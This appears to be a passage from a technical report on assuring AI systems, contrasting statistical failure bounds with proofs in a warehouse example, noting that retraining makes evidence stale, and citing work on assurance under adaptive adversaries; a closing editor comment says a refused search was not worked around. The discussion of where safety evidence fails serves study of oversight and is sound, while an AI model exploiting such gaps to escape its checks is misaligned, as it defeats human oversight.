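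In the first warehouse, 10,000 random runs without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.03%. That limit rises to 0.15% in the building with west-facing windows, where glare 9 is five times as common. A proof that covered every configuration would still hold there, because it doesn't depend on how often each one occurs. Neither the limit nor the proof would apply to a type of floor that wasn't in the model.

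Retraining also makes old evidence out of date. Corsi and colleagues compared versions of a grid-world policy from a short stretch near the end of training, when its performance had levelled off, and found that the inputs that broke the rule had moved to different parts of the grid. A team that updates its policy every week would need to repeat its proofs and searches every week. More generally, Singh (2026) points out in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that using test results to justify deployment also requires an argument about how the system will behave after the assessment ends.

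<!-- Note to the editor, not part of the section: Goldwasser et al.'s theorem is left out. The researcher's search for it was refused with an instruction to go on without it, so I did not supply it from memory. The researcher's notes also mark S1, S2, S3, S5 and S7 as coming from searches close in subject to refused ones; check that you are content to use them. -->
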